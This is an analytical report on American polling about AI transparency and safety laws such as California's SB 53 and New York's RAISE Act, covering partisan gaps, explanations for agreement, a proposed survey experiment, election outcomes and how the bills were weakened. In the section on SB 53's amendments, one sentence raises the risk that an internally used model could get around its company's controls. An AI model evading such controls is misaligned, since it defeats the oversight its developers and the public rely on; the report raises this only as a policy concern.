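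There is almost no evidence that support for transparency is less partisan than support for licensing. The only wide partisan gap in the middle group comes from a forced-choice question, and no pollster asked about a transparency measure in that format. Transparency had more support than licensing in one survey and less in another.

These conclusions concern total support. In state polls, the partisan gap in strong support was 15 points for whistleblower protection in California and averaged 19 points across the duties polled in Massachusetts. The national results don't break down strong support for licensing or bans by party, so we can't tell from them whether the gap is wider for those policies.

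All these gaps are modest by the standards of American politics. Those in the table are all smaller than the 23-point gap on Verasight's stock-transfer proposal, which 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported when the question left out Sanders's name. Questions about rival politicians naturally split their supporters more than questions about policy do. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether Kamala Harris would handle various issues better than Donald Trump, the parties were 65 points apart even on AI regulation, and at least 75 points apart on immigration, inflation and the economy.

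### Age, race and place

Broad support should also mean support across groups other than parties, and disclosure has no clear advantage on that measure. In Verasight's survey, support for publishing test results was 13 points lower among adults under 30 than among those aged 65 and over. Support for the power to block a release was only 4 points lower among the younger group (80% against 84%), although publishing test results had more support in both groups.

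Support for formal review among the AI Policy Institute's respondents varied much more by age and race than by party. Among voters under 35, 44% supported it, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over. Seventy per cent of white voters supported it, compared with 50% of Black voters. Only 185 respondents were Black, but the 20-point gap is still well beyond the margin of error. Black voters are mostly Democrats, so their lower support may partly explain why Democrats as a whole were no more likely than Republicans to support formal review.

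Support for disclosure may differ less between Republican and Democratic states than support for the government test does. In the University of Maryland's survey, support for the test was 74% in the most Republican states and 85% in the most Democratic ones, a gap of 11 points. The gap for disclosing training information was 7 points. With roughly 300 people in each group of states, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance.

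## Why might transparency rules attract wider agreement?

Transparency rules probably have more support than bans because they forbid nothing. Voters in both parties probably agree on these rules because they worry about AI and have heard few clear signals from their own leaders. Distrust of government is a weaker explanation, since most people also want officials to have real power over AI. People's tendency to agree with pollsters may raise support, but it cannot account for much of the agreement between the parties. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these explanations directly.

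Transparency measures attract only modestly wider agreement than other AI rules. They are more popular than bans, but not reliably more popular or less partisan than licensing. An explanation that predicts strong public resistance to licensing therefore overstates the difference.

### Distrust of companies and government

People who trust neither AI companies nor government might support disclosure rules because the rules make companies release information without letting officials decide what companies build. If this is the main reason for the wider agreement, we would expect people who distrust government to prefer disclosure to licensing, and to reject licensing when warned about the power of officials.

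Distrust of both technology companies and the Trump administration on AI is common. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, found that 70% distrusted technology companies to give safety enough priority, including 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. A month later, 55% of registered voters had little or no trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, according to Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026).

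*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results of the RAND survey of 2,000 American adults. In the survey, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten, and 48% rated it ten. When respondents were asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, the most common single answer was "none of the above". Among those who did choose an institution, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and private firms. Fewer picked the US government or private firms alone.

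Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who distrust every option could also have chosen it. The question also concerned running AI systems rather than regulating the companies that make them.

Their statistical model is more informative about the link between trust and oversight. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 12% (e^0.111 ≈ 1.12), other things being equal, while their odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9% (e^−0.097 ≈ 0.91). People who cared more about monitoring were therefore slightly more willing to rely on government, the opposite of what the distrust explanation predicts.

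Many Californians also want strong AI laws despite distrusting the government to control AI. In TechEquity's 2025 survey, 35% trusted the state government to control AI and 59% did not. For the federal government, the figures were 32% and 64%. Yet 70% wanted strong laws, so at least 29% (70 + 59 − 100) wanted strong laws and distrusted the state government.

One reason may be fear that the industry will influence officials. Participants in the survey's two focus groups worried about this more than about officials having too much power, and one feared that corporations would control "whatever commission we set up". Someone with that fear might prefer published safety plans to a private arrangement between a company and its regulator, but they might equally want a stronger regulator with better protection from lobbyists.

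Distrust is a particularly poor explanation for Republican support. Politico and the University of California, Berkeley's Citrin Center and Possibility Lab polled 1,445 registered voters in California in the summer of 2025. According to a reposted copy of the Politico article, *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), 58% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats trusted technology companies to make good policy decisions about AI, and 59% of Republicans trusted the federal government to do so.

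At most 41% of California's Republicans can therefore have distrusted both the companies and the federal government. In Carnegie's survey that summer, 84% of the state's Republicans supported whistleblower protection, so at least about half of those supporters must have trusted one or both institutions. The parties also differed by 15 points in trust in companies but by only 2 points in support for whistleblower protection.

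Trust in government partly depends on who runs it. Democrats in California were much more likely to trust the state government or their own party, according to the Politico article. In a 2025 national Pew Research Center survey cited by The Washington Times (2026), 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning adults had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI well, compared with 44% of all adults.

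The University of Maryland survey (questionnaire in Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) is the best test of whether fear of officials changes people's minds. Respondents read five objections to compulsory testing of AI that makes important decisions about people. The most persuasive was that testing would give federal bureaucrats excessive power and let them build their own biases into the tests, which 69% found convincing, including 73% of Republicans. But 79% still supported compulsory testing, so at least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) found this objection convincing and supported the tests anyway.

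Disclosure raised similar worries. On a proposal for companies to tell the government on request how they had trained their AI, 66% were convinced by the objection that the Constitution does not let officials search private property whenever they like. People seem to recognize that giving officials information also gives them some power. People might be less bothered if companies published the information for everyone, but the survey did not ask about that.

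Support for a government agency is also hard to reconcile with the distrust explanation. In the Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, and in Verasight's poll 81% would let the federal government block risky releases. The two could be reconciled if people accept government power as long as no single group controls it. This would fit the word "bipartisan" in the Harris question, the popularity of partnerships in the RAND survey, and the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) finding that Californians want industry, government, universities and civil society all to help develop safeguards.

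This revised version is plausible, but it no longer explains why transparency rules would be more popular than other rules. If it is right, outside review should be as popular as disclosure, and in Verasight's poll each had 89% support.

### A rule that seems cheap and forbids nothing

Under a disclosure law, a company can still release whatever products it likes, so ordinary users lose nothing obvious. If this is why people support such laws, support should fall as rules become more restrictive, and mentioning a downside should reduce it further.

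Backers of SB 53 stressed how little it would change. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, said the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and noted that it created no new liability for harms caused by AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the company already did the kind of testing and reporting the bill required.

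Research on other disclosure laws suggests why voters might overlook the costs of transparency rules. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of transparency policies in areas such as food labelling and pollution, argues that the costs fall on a few organisations while the benefits are spread over many people. Those organisations then have a strong reason to fight over the details, and most voters have little reason to follow the dispute.

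Several poll results fit this explanation. Bans have less support than disclosure, fines were the least popular of the nine duties in Massachusetts, and fewer people strongly supported a power to block releases than strongly supported publishing test results.

Legislators' votes are less clear evidence. The California Assembly passed SB 1047, the earlier testing bill, by 48 votes to 15 (CalMatters, 2024) and SB 53, the lighter bill, by 59 to 7 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). In the state Senate, the final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, while the first vote on SB 1047 was 32 to 1. The Senate took that first vote three months before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, so the two Senate votes came at different stages of the bills' passage.

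The Maryland survey provides stronger evidence against the idea that low cost is decisive. In that survey, 60% of respondents found it convincing that compulsory testing would hurt innovation and that companies would pass the expense on to consumers. Even so, support for testing was five points higher than support for the lighter duty to disclose training information.

Transparency rules may attract wider agreement because they are cheap or because they forbid nothing, and the evidence is better for the second explanation. A test or licence can be expensive, but unlike a permanent ban, it allows a company to go ahead once it has met the conditions. Support drops mainly when the proposal is a ban, which suggests that people readily accept conditions on AI but are more reluctant to give up the technology. No pollster appears to have attached a price to a disclosure law, so how much cost people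 would accept for disclosure is unknown.

### Resemblance to familiar duties

American law already requires aircraft operators to report accidents and manufacturers to report dangerous defects. Someone who knows little about AI could support incident reporting because it sounds like these existing rules. If so, the AI rules most like familiar ones should be the most popular, and reminding people of the familiar rules should increase support.

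Campaigners for SB 53 made similar comparisons. In the press release from Wiener's office, the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Darius Emrani, a former self-driving car engineer, argued that transparency had made self-driving cars safer.

The Massachusetts results are consistent with this. Strong support was highest for reporting threats to life within 24 hours and for protecting whistleblowers, both of which are easy to imagine in an airline or a factory. But these duties also sound the most urgent, and that, rather than familiarity, may explain their popularity.

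The Maryland survey came closest to testing a comparison. One argument for compulsory testing was that government already takes a preventive approach to new drugs and chemicals, and 83% of respondents found it convincing. Between 77% and 84% found each of the other four arguments for testing convincing, so the comparison was no more persuasive than the rest. The objection to testing, which 60% found convincing, included the claim that these AI programs are nothing like new drugs because in most cases they just do tasks that people used to do.

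Familiarity also doesn't explain why people would prefer disclosure to licensing, though it may help explain why they accept so many kinds of AI regulation. Americans know that new medicines need official approval, which is a form of licensing, at least as well as they know that airlines report accidents. To test the explanation properly, a pollster would have to mention a familiar duty to a random half of respondents, and none appears to have done so.

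### Shared worries and few partisan signals

On some political questions, nearly everyone has the same goal. *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (Stokes, 1963) calls these valence issues. Hardly anyone favours corruption, for instance, so parties argue about who would reduce it rather than whether to. Preventing AI disasters may also be a valence issue.

Democrats and Republicans both worry about AI. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe a national poll from April 2025 in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the same poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation. Party made no significant difference once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. Controlling for ideology removes much of what separates the parties,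 so this result is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, but a 12-point gap is still small for a question about strict regulation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also concluded from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults that AI was not a polarised issue.

Demand Progress's poll shows how unusual this is. It asked the same people whether they were more worried about too much regulation or too little, first for AI and then for business in general:

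| More worried that government will not regulate enough | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 71% | 62% | 9 |
| Business in general | 65% | 25% | 40 |

Among Republicans, 61% feared that government would regulate business too much, and 62% feared that it would regulate AI too little. At least 23% (62 + 61 − 100) therefore held both fears, and they seem to see AI as different from an ordinary business question.

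Voters who share a goal may still disagree about a particular law, because they may follow their party's leaders. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge either a generous or a harsh welfare scheme. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous scheme and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told students which party backed the scheme, they mostly followed their own party, whatever the scheme contained. If party signals are this powerful, agreement on transparency could depend on voters not knowing where their party stands.

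New York's RAISE Act had clear bipartisan support in the State Senate, even though the bill was then still much tougher than a disclosure law. It passed by 58 to 1 in June 2025. Only 41 of the chamber's 63 members were Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* lists the Republicans Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello among the bill's cosponsors.

In California, SB 53 had less bipartisan support than its vote totals suggest. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the main disclosure duties. Wiener's office called the final passage bipartisan, but only four of the Assembly's 20 Republicans are among the 59 yes votes listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Both of the bill's sponsors were Democrats. SB 53 was less restrictive than New York's bill but won a smaller share of Republican votes, which is further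 evidence that a bill's restrictiveness alone does not determine how legislators divide.

Republican voters could find leaders of their own party on either side of the debate over state AI laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from the president's budget bill, after several Republicans objected to the moratorium (The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025)). Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed it, according to Eichen and colleagues. But Politico reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration had told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill containing transparency requirements.

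Companies were also divided. KQED reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, while large business and technology groups still opposed it. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat voluntary commitments as sufficient, according to the Politico article on the California poll. A company's endorsement might put some voters off, since many adults in Verasight's poll suspected that AI companies proposed regulations mainly for their own benefit.

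Demand Progress's poll hints at how stronger party signals could divide opinion. When a question described a bill to stop states regulating AI but didn't name a party, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought states should be allowed to make their own laws. A later question described Republicans as trying to put the policy into the annual defence bill and Democrats as opposing this. This time, 65% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans thought the policy should be left out, so the partisan gap grew from 10 points to 33.

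The later question also gave arguments and asked about the defence bill, so this was not an experiment. But the partisan gap was still wide, at 23 points, when the poll returned to the general subject without naming a party: 61% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans wanted states to be free to go beyond a federal minimum. Respondents may have remembered which side their party was on.

Shared worry and weak party signals are the best available explanation for the parties' agreement. This explanation also correctly predicts that licensing will be about as bipartisan as disclosure, as long as politicians have not made either into a party cause. But the agreement could be fragile. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. This widening gap had not yet divided the parties on disclosure in June 2026,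 when Verasight found a two-point difference.

### Acquiescence and missing costs

Finally, much of the agreement may come from people's tendency to agree with survey statements and from questions that mention no drawbacks. If so, support should fall and a partisan gap should appear when people have to choose between two options.

The Maryland survey shows clear signs of acquiescence. Respondents rated 26 arguments about AI policy, half for the proposals and half against, and each was convincing to a majority. For example, 83% were convinced that government had a duty to prevent harm from AI before it happened, and 60% that government should intervene only after clear evidence of a problem, so at least 43% must have found both arguments convincing.

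Yet acquiescence has a limited effect on the partisan gap. Suppose a share *a* of each party would support anything, and a share *s* of the rest support the rule on its merits. Measured support is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*,

and the measured gap between the parties is (1 − *a*) times the real one. If a fifth of people would support anything, Verasight's two-point gap on disclosure would really be 2.5 points, and its 89% support would be 86% among everyone else. To shrink a real gap of ten points to two, 80% of people would have to agree automatically.

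Acquiescence could hide a larger partisan gap if it were much more common among Republicans. If 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported a rule on its merits, and no Democrats agreed automatically, a third of Republicans would have to agree automatically for the measured gap to disappear. The actual difference in acquiescence between the parties seems much smaller. On average, each of the ten arguments about compulsory testing convinced 76% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats.

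Democrats and Republicans also agree when a poll makes them choose between two options. Demand Progress asked whether developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models or should decide for themselves whether their models are safe. Standards were chosen by 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans. Respondents can't simply say yes to such a question, although letting companies decide for themselves is an unattractive alternative.

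Leaving costs out of the question may matter more. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 poll on SB 1047, the partisan gap was ten points wider for the bill, which was presented with arguments on both sides, than for safety measures presented without arguments. But the Maryland respondents also heard both sides, and Republicans and Democrats still differed by only one point on disclosure to government. One-sided questions therefore raise total support and may hide a partisan gap, but not always.

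### An experiment to separate the explanations

A pollster could test all five explanations in one survey. Each respondent would judge one randomly chosen rule: a requirement to publish a safety plan, a requirement to get government approval before release, or a ban on more powerful models. Each respondent would also see randomly and separately chosen versions of five other features.

| Explanation | Feature that varies | Result that would support it |
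|---|---|---|
| Distrust of government | A federal agency or an independent body enforces the rule | The independent body raises support for government approval more than for safety plans, mostly among people who distrust government |
| Low cost | No cost, or the same rise in the price of AI services for every rule | Stating the same cost narrows the differences in support between the rules |
| Familiarity | No comparison, or a comparison with an existing law | The comparison raises support, most of all where a rule has a close counterpart |
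| Few partisan signals | No party named, or one party's leaders in favour and the other's against | The partisan gap widens by a similar amount for every rule |
| Acquiescence | Support or oppose, or a choice between the rule and leaving the matter to companies | The choice lowers support and widens the partisan gap |

Bans would still be less popular if people object to forbidding a technology regardless of the cost. The experiment could therefore separate the effect of low cost from the effect of forbidding nothing, which existing polls cannot do. The pollster would have to use real party positions or tell respondents afterwards that the positions were invented.

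The question would have 96 versions (3 × 2⁵), but each comparison of features would use the whole sample. With support near 70% and a design effect of 1.8, about 14,000 respondents would be enough to estimate how much more a feature affects support for one rule than another, with a margin of error of 5 points. If 44% of respondents belonged to each party, the same sample would give a margin of about 4 points for the effect of party signals on the overall partisan gap. The margin would be about 11 points for how much more those signals divide people over licensing than over disclosure.

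## Do voters know about these laws, and has their support influenced elections or legislation?

Few voters have heard of these laws, and there is no good evidence that support for them has decided an election. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in June 2026 to one of the bill's co-sponsors. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress that November. Public support may have helped both states pass some kind of law, but after companies objected, legislators and governors dropped or weakened several of the provisions that pollsters had asked about.

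### What voters had heard

In the 2026 survey by MassINC Polling Group, 80% of Massachusetts voters had heard at least a fair amount about AI, but only 13% had heard that much about their legislature's efforts to create safety rules for powerful systems. Another 47% had heard "not very much" about those efforts and 34% had heard nothing. When then asked about the proposed package, 75% supported it. Even if all of the 13% were in favour, at least 62% of voters (75 − 13), or more than four-fifths of the supporters, backed the package although they had not reported hearing much about the legislature's efforts.

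Most of these people must have formed their opinion during the interview, using the pollster's description and what they already thought about large companies and dangerous products. Their answers are still useful to a legislator because they suggest how voters would react to a similar description in the news, and that few start out with an objection. They don't show whether voters will notice how the legislator votes, or feel the same way after a month of hostile advertising. They are also a poor guide to details, since someone who first heard of a bill a few seconds ago has probably not considered whether companies need 15 days to report an incident or could do it in 72 hours.

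Few voters bring up regulation without prompting. The poll asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to say in their own words what concerned them most, and 6% mentioned a lack of regulation or ethics. Among people who were unsure about AI, 9% said that they wanted regulation or that their view depended on it. Together, the people who gave these answers were about 6% of all voters (0.65 × 6 + 0.19 × 9). The questions were about people's feelings towards AI, not what government should do, so they understate the demand for rules. But 6% is far below the 86% who supported making companies explain how they handle major risks.

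People worry more about other dangers of AI than about the ones these laws address. In the Carnegie Endowment's survey, 38% of Californians counted AI-assisted chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their main worries, compared with 72% for intrusions on privacy. In a second survey of the state, reported in TechEquity (2025), 64% were concerned about deepfakes, 59% about disinformation and 55% about lower wages, but only 34% about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. Unlike Carnegie, TechEquity had a reason to emphasise this result, because it campaigns on the nearer-term harms.

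People take extreme risks seriously when a pollster raises them. In Massachusetts, 82% of those polled thought it likely that, without regulations, AI would create serious risks such as weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks. A legislator can therefore expect voters to accept the case for a disclosure law, but many would probably rather hear about privacy or jobs.

AI as a whole also matters less to voters than many other issues. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th, although it had gained more importance than any other issue, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. In the poll that Bores's new organisation commissioned in September, AI ranked last of 13 issues.

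### Would voters reward a candidate for supporting the RAISE Act?

In a May 2025 Beacon Research poll of New Yorkers, 64% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act and 4% said less likely, according to Shelter. He presented this to legislators as a sign that supporting the act would win them votes.

Asking voters whether a policy makes them more or less likely to support a candidate is a bad way to measure how the policy affects votes. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often answer such questions by reporting their current opinion, not how much the information changed it. In one of their examples, a pollster asked Alabama voters in 2017 whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. Hardly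 any of them can have liked Moore better because of the allegations, so they were probably saying that they supported him anyway.

Graham and Coppock tested this explanation in a series of experiments. They let a random group of respondents state their overall opinion first and then asked how the information had changed it. People who had already stated their opinion exaggerated the change much less. The researchers recommend replacing the usual question with two:

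1. Remind respondents of the information and ask for their present opinion.
2. Ask how they would have answered if they had not known the information.

The difference between the answers estimates how much people believe the information changed their view. When Graham and Coppock used this method to ask about the revelations that led to Donald Trump's first impeachment, 72% of respondents reported no change in their support for impeaching him. The average change was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. People can be wrong about what they would have thought, so a randomised experiment is better where one is possible.

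Beacon's 64% may therefore consist largely of people who liked the bill and were repeating their approval. Many voters also have little room to become "more likely" to support a candidate, because loyal Democrats and Republicans will vote for their own party's candidate in November whatever they think about AI.

A poll in Bores's district shows how easily popular policies produce high figures. AARP (2026), an advocacy group for people aged 50 and over, surveyed 416 Democrats in that age group shortly before the primary. It asked whether each of three positions would make them more likely to vote for a candidate, and separately which initiative they most wanted their next representative to prioritise.

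| Position | More likely to vote for the candidate | Chose it as the top priority |
|---|---|---|
| Full Social Security payments | 92% | 24% |
| Support for unpaid family caregivers | 79% | 2% |
| Protection from fraud and scams | 76% | 4% |

Nearly four-fifths of the older Democrats AARP polled in one district said that support for caregivers would make them more likely to back a candidate, but only one in fifty put it first. The RAISE Act's 64% is lower than all three AARP figures, although it comes from Beacon's poll of the whole state. When AARP asked which of 11 issues mattered most to their vote, 49% chose threats to democracy, but the list did not include AI.

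A rough calculation shows how much the real effect depends on awareness. Suppose that a share *a* of voters know that two candidates disagree about the law, that *S* and *O* are the shares who support and oppose it, and that a share *w* of those who know would change their vote because of it. The net gain for the candidate who supports the law is

*a* × *w* × (*S* − *O*).

In Massachusetts, support for the legislation exceeded opposition by 62 points, and 13% of voters had heard at least a fair amount about it. If a tenth of those voters would change their vote over it, which is a guess and probably a generous one, a candidate who supported it would gain about 0.8% of the vote. If heavy advertising raised awareness to 80%, the gain would be about 5%. If both candidates supported the legislation, neither would gain votes from it.

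### Alex Bores in New York

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. He centred his campaign on AI regulation. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* called the race one of the purest tests of voter sentiment on AI in the 2026 elections.

His main opponent in the industry was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In December 2025, Axios reported that the network had begun running advertisements in the district claiming the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". The first claim suggests that the network did not expect to win many votes by arguing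 against AI safety.

Rogelberg reports that groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million to support Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* attributes roughly $13 million of the spending for Bores to Public First, a network whose backers include Anthropic. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, who won the primary.

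The table shows how the four leading candidates did. The March poll was Leading the Future's own, reported in Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The last row gives the results with 85% of the vote counted, from the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

| | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
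|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, March 2026 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | — |
| Emerson College Polling, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| AARP, 27 May–1 June (aged 50 and over) | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| Primary result, 23 June | 35% | 39% | — | — | — |

Some of Bores's allies thought the industry's attacks had helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Bores gained 24 points between the March poll and the count, but Lasher gained 33 in the same period without significant help from AI companies. Both men probably picked up undecided voters and former supporters of Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, as his campaign faded. Leading the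 Future had also been attacking Bores for about three months when the March poll was taken, so any backlash was slow to develop. The network had an interest in making Bores look weak, but a poll for his rival George Conway also put him at 11%.

This race is a weak test mainly because Lasher also supported the RAISE Act, which he had co-sponsored in the State Assembly. He also wanted a moratorium on new data centres. A voter who chose solely by the criterion in Beacon's question had no reason to prefer Bores.

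Bores's rivals in turn used the money supporting him against him. In a debate reported by City & State (2026), Schlossberg said the most important question was whether regulators were "in the pocket of the AI industry". Lasher pointed to another super PAC supporting Bores, which had received money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". A voter who wanted strict AI rules could easily have chosen Lasher because no AI company was helping him.

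Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including endorsements from Governor Hochul and from Nadler, for whom he had once worked. Brad Carson, the chair of Public First, said before the vote that a very narrow defeat for Bores would still prove that AI regulation had political support, but he warned against "reading too much" into the result. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Rogelberg he was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters. His group had opposed SB 53 and so had an interest in this view, but polls on how important voters consider AI support it.

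No published survey appears to have asked the district's voters whether the RAISE Act affected their choice. The result shows only that a candidate who had made AI safety his main cause, and faced $8 million in attacks for it, still came within about four points of winning.

### Scott Wiener and the other contests

Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat of former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, one of the best-known critics of his earlier bill, SB 1047. Pelosi endorsed San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). In preliminary results from the June primary, Wiener had 41%, Chan about 29% and Saikat Chakrabarti nearly 15% (Rodríguez, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*, 2026). Wiener led Chan by 55.5% to 44.5% when she conceded on 4 November (Zhou and Rivano Barros,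 *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

AI money played a smaller part here than in Manhattan. Legis1 reports that Public First Action, part of the same network that supported Bores, gave $500,000 to a super PAC called Abundant Future. That group spent much of its money attacking Chakrabarti in the primary. According to Gazetteer SF, Chan's side called Wiener "bought and paid for by Big AI". In both cities, opponents portrayed a legislator who had written an AI safety law as the industry's candidate. Voters who knew little about the laws may have found this claim hard to check.

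There is no sign that SB 53 was decisive in Wiener's victory or that it hurt his campaign. He already had a long record in the state Senate and a large base of donors in technology and crypto, and he had won the primary by 12 points.

A state race in Utah involved a transparency bill more directly. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. He refused, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his June race for the Utah Senate, Axios reported. Defying the White House on this issue did not stop him from winning in a Republican state, but his win does not show that the bill gained him votes.

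Both sides in the national contest have pointed to their win rates, which are misleading. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First Action's candidates had won everywhere except in Bores's district. Groups with opposite aims can both have high win rates if they mostly support favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

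The November results looked worse for the industry. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the PACs' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won control of Congress that day, and Republicans were losing competitive seats for many reasons. Blaming AI policy would require showing that industry-backed Republicans did worse than similar Republicans without that backing.

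When AI affected a race, the issue was usually data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes voters' anger over them as a factor in key contests. People can see a data centre and may worry about their electricity bills, but a missing safety plan doesn't affect their daily lives. In July, Axios observed that candidates were not "definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), and that seems to have remained true of safety rules in November.

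### The veto and the weakening of SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 although most polls showed clear majorities in favour. According to Rogelberg, he did so because the bill might stifle innovation and was too broad. Respondents in the AI Policy Institute's polls had heard the argument about innovation, and most had supported the bill anyway. Newsom may have doubted those polls, since campaigners for the bill had paid for several of them and the Chamber of Commerce was promoting one with the opposite result. Or he may have found the objections convincing regardless of what voters thought.

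SB 53 passed, but only after legislators had made it considerably weaker to meet opponents' objections. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), besides dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold, they:

- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally from the public disclosure rules;
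- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith;
- prevented cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject;
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

The change on internal models matters because a company can use a powerful model on its own work long before selling access to it, and the model might get around the company's controls during that time. SB 53 still requires the company to explain in a published plan how it handles this danger. But the company sends summaries of its assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the plan with what the company found.

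No published poll appears to have asked Californians whether the penalty should be $1 million or $10 million, or whether assessments of internal models should be public, so legislators had no measure of public opinion to follow on those points. They did know industry's views, since the committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups as opposed unless legislators amended the bill.

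### What happened to the RAISE Act

In December 2025, Governor Hochul tried to replace the text of New York's tougher bill with wording almost identical to SB 53. AI companies had asked for this change, according to Axios. A person familiar with the negotiations said her draft dropped the ban on releasing models posing an unreasonable risk of harm and the duty to adopt detailed safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk. It also dropped requirements that would have applied to future models from foreign developers such as DeepSeek.

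The final law was a compromise. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports but did not restore the ban on risky releases, which TechRepublic had described as a crucial part of the bill. This makes the law harder to credit to public opinion, because the sponsors did rather well on incident reporting, which Beacon's respondents do not seem to have heard about, while the testing and safeguards covered in Beacon's poll were left largely to the companies.

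The table sets some of the provisions in the polls beside the ones in the laws.

| What respondents considered | Result | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and a detailed plan (Carnegie Endowment, California, 2025) | 77% agreed | SB 53 requires a published plan but sets no testing standard |
| Tests before release, and safeguards if they reveal serious threats (Beacon, in Shelter, New York, 2025) | 84% support | The RAISE Act requires developers to describe their own tests and safeguards |
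| Whistleblower protection that includes contractors and any safety concern (AI Policy Institute, California, 2024) | 69% to 17% over a narrower version | SB 53 leaves out contractors and limits which dangers count |
| Safety plans without redactions (AI Policy Institute, California, 2024) | 51% to 25% in favour | California and New York both allow redactions |
| Reports of serious problems to the Attorney General within 15 days (MassINC Polling Group, Massachusetts, 2026) | 86% support | California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but the reports go to other agencies |
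| Fines of up to $1 million per violation (MassINC Polling Group, Massachusetts, 2026) | 77% support | California has the same maximum; New York's rises to $3 million |

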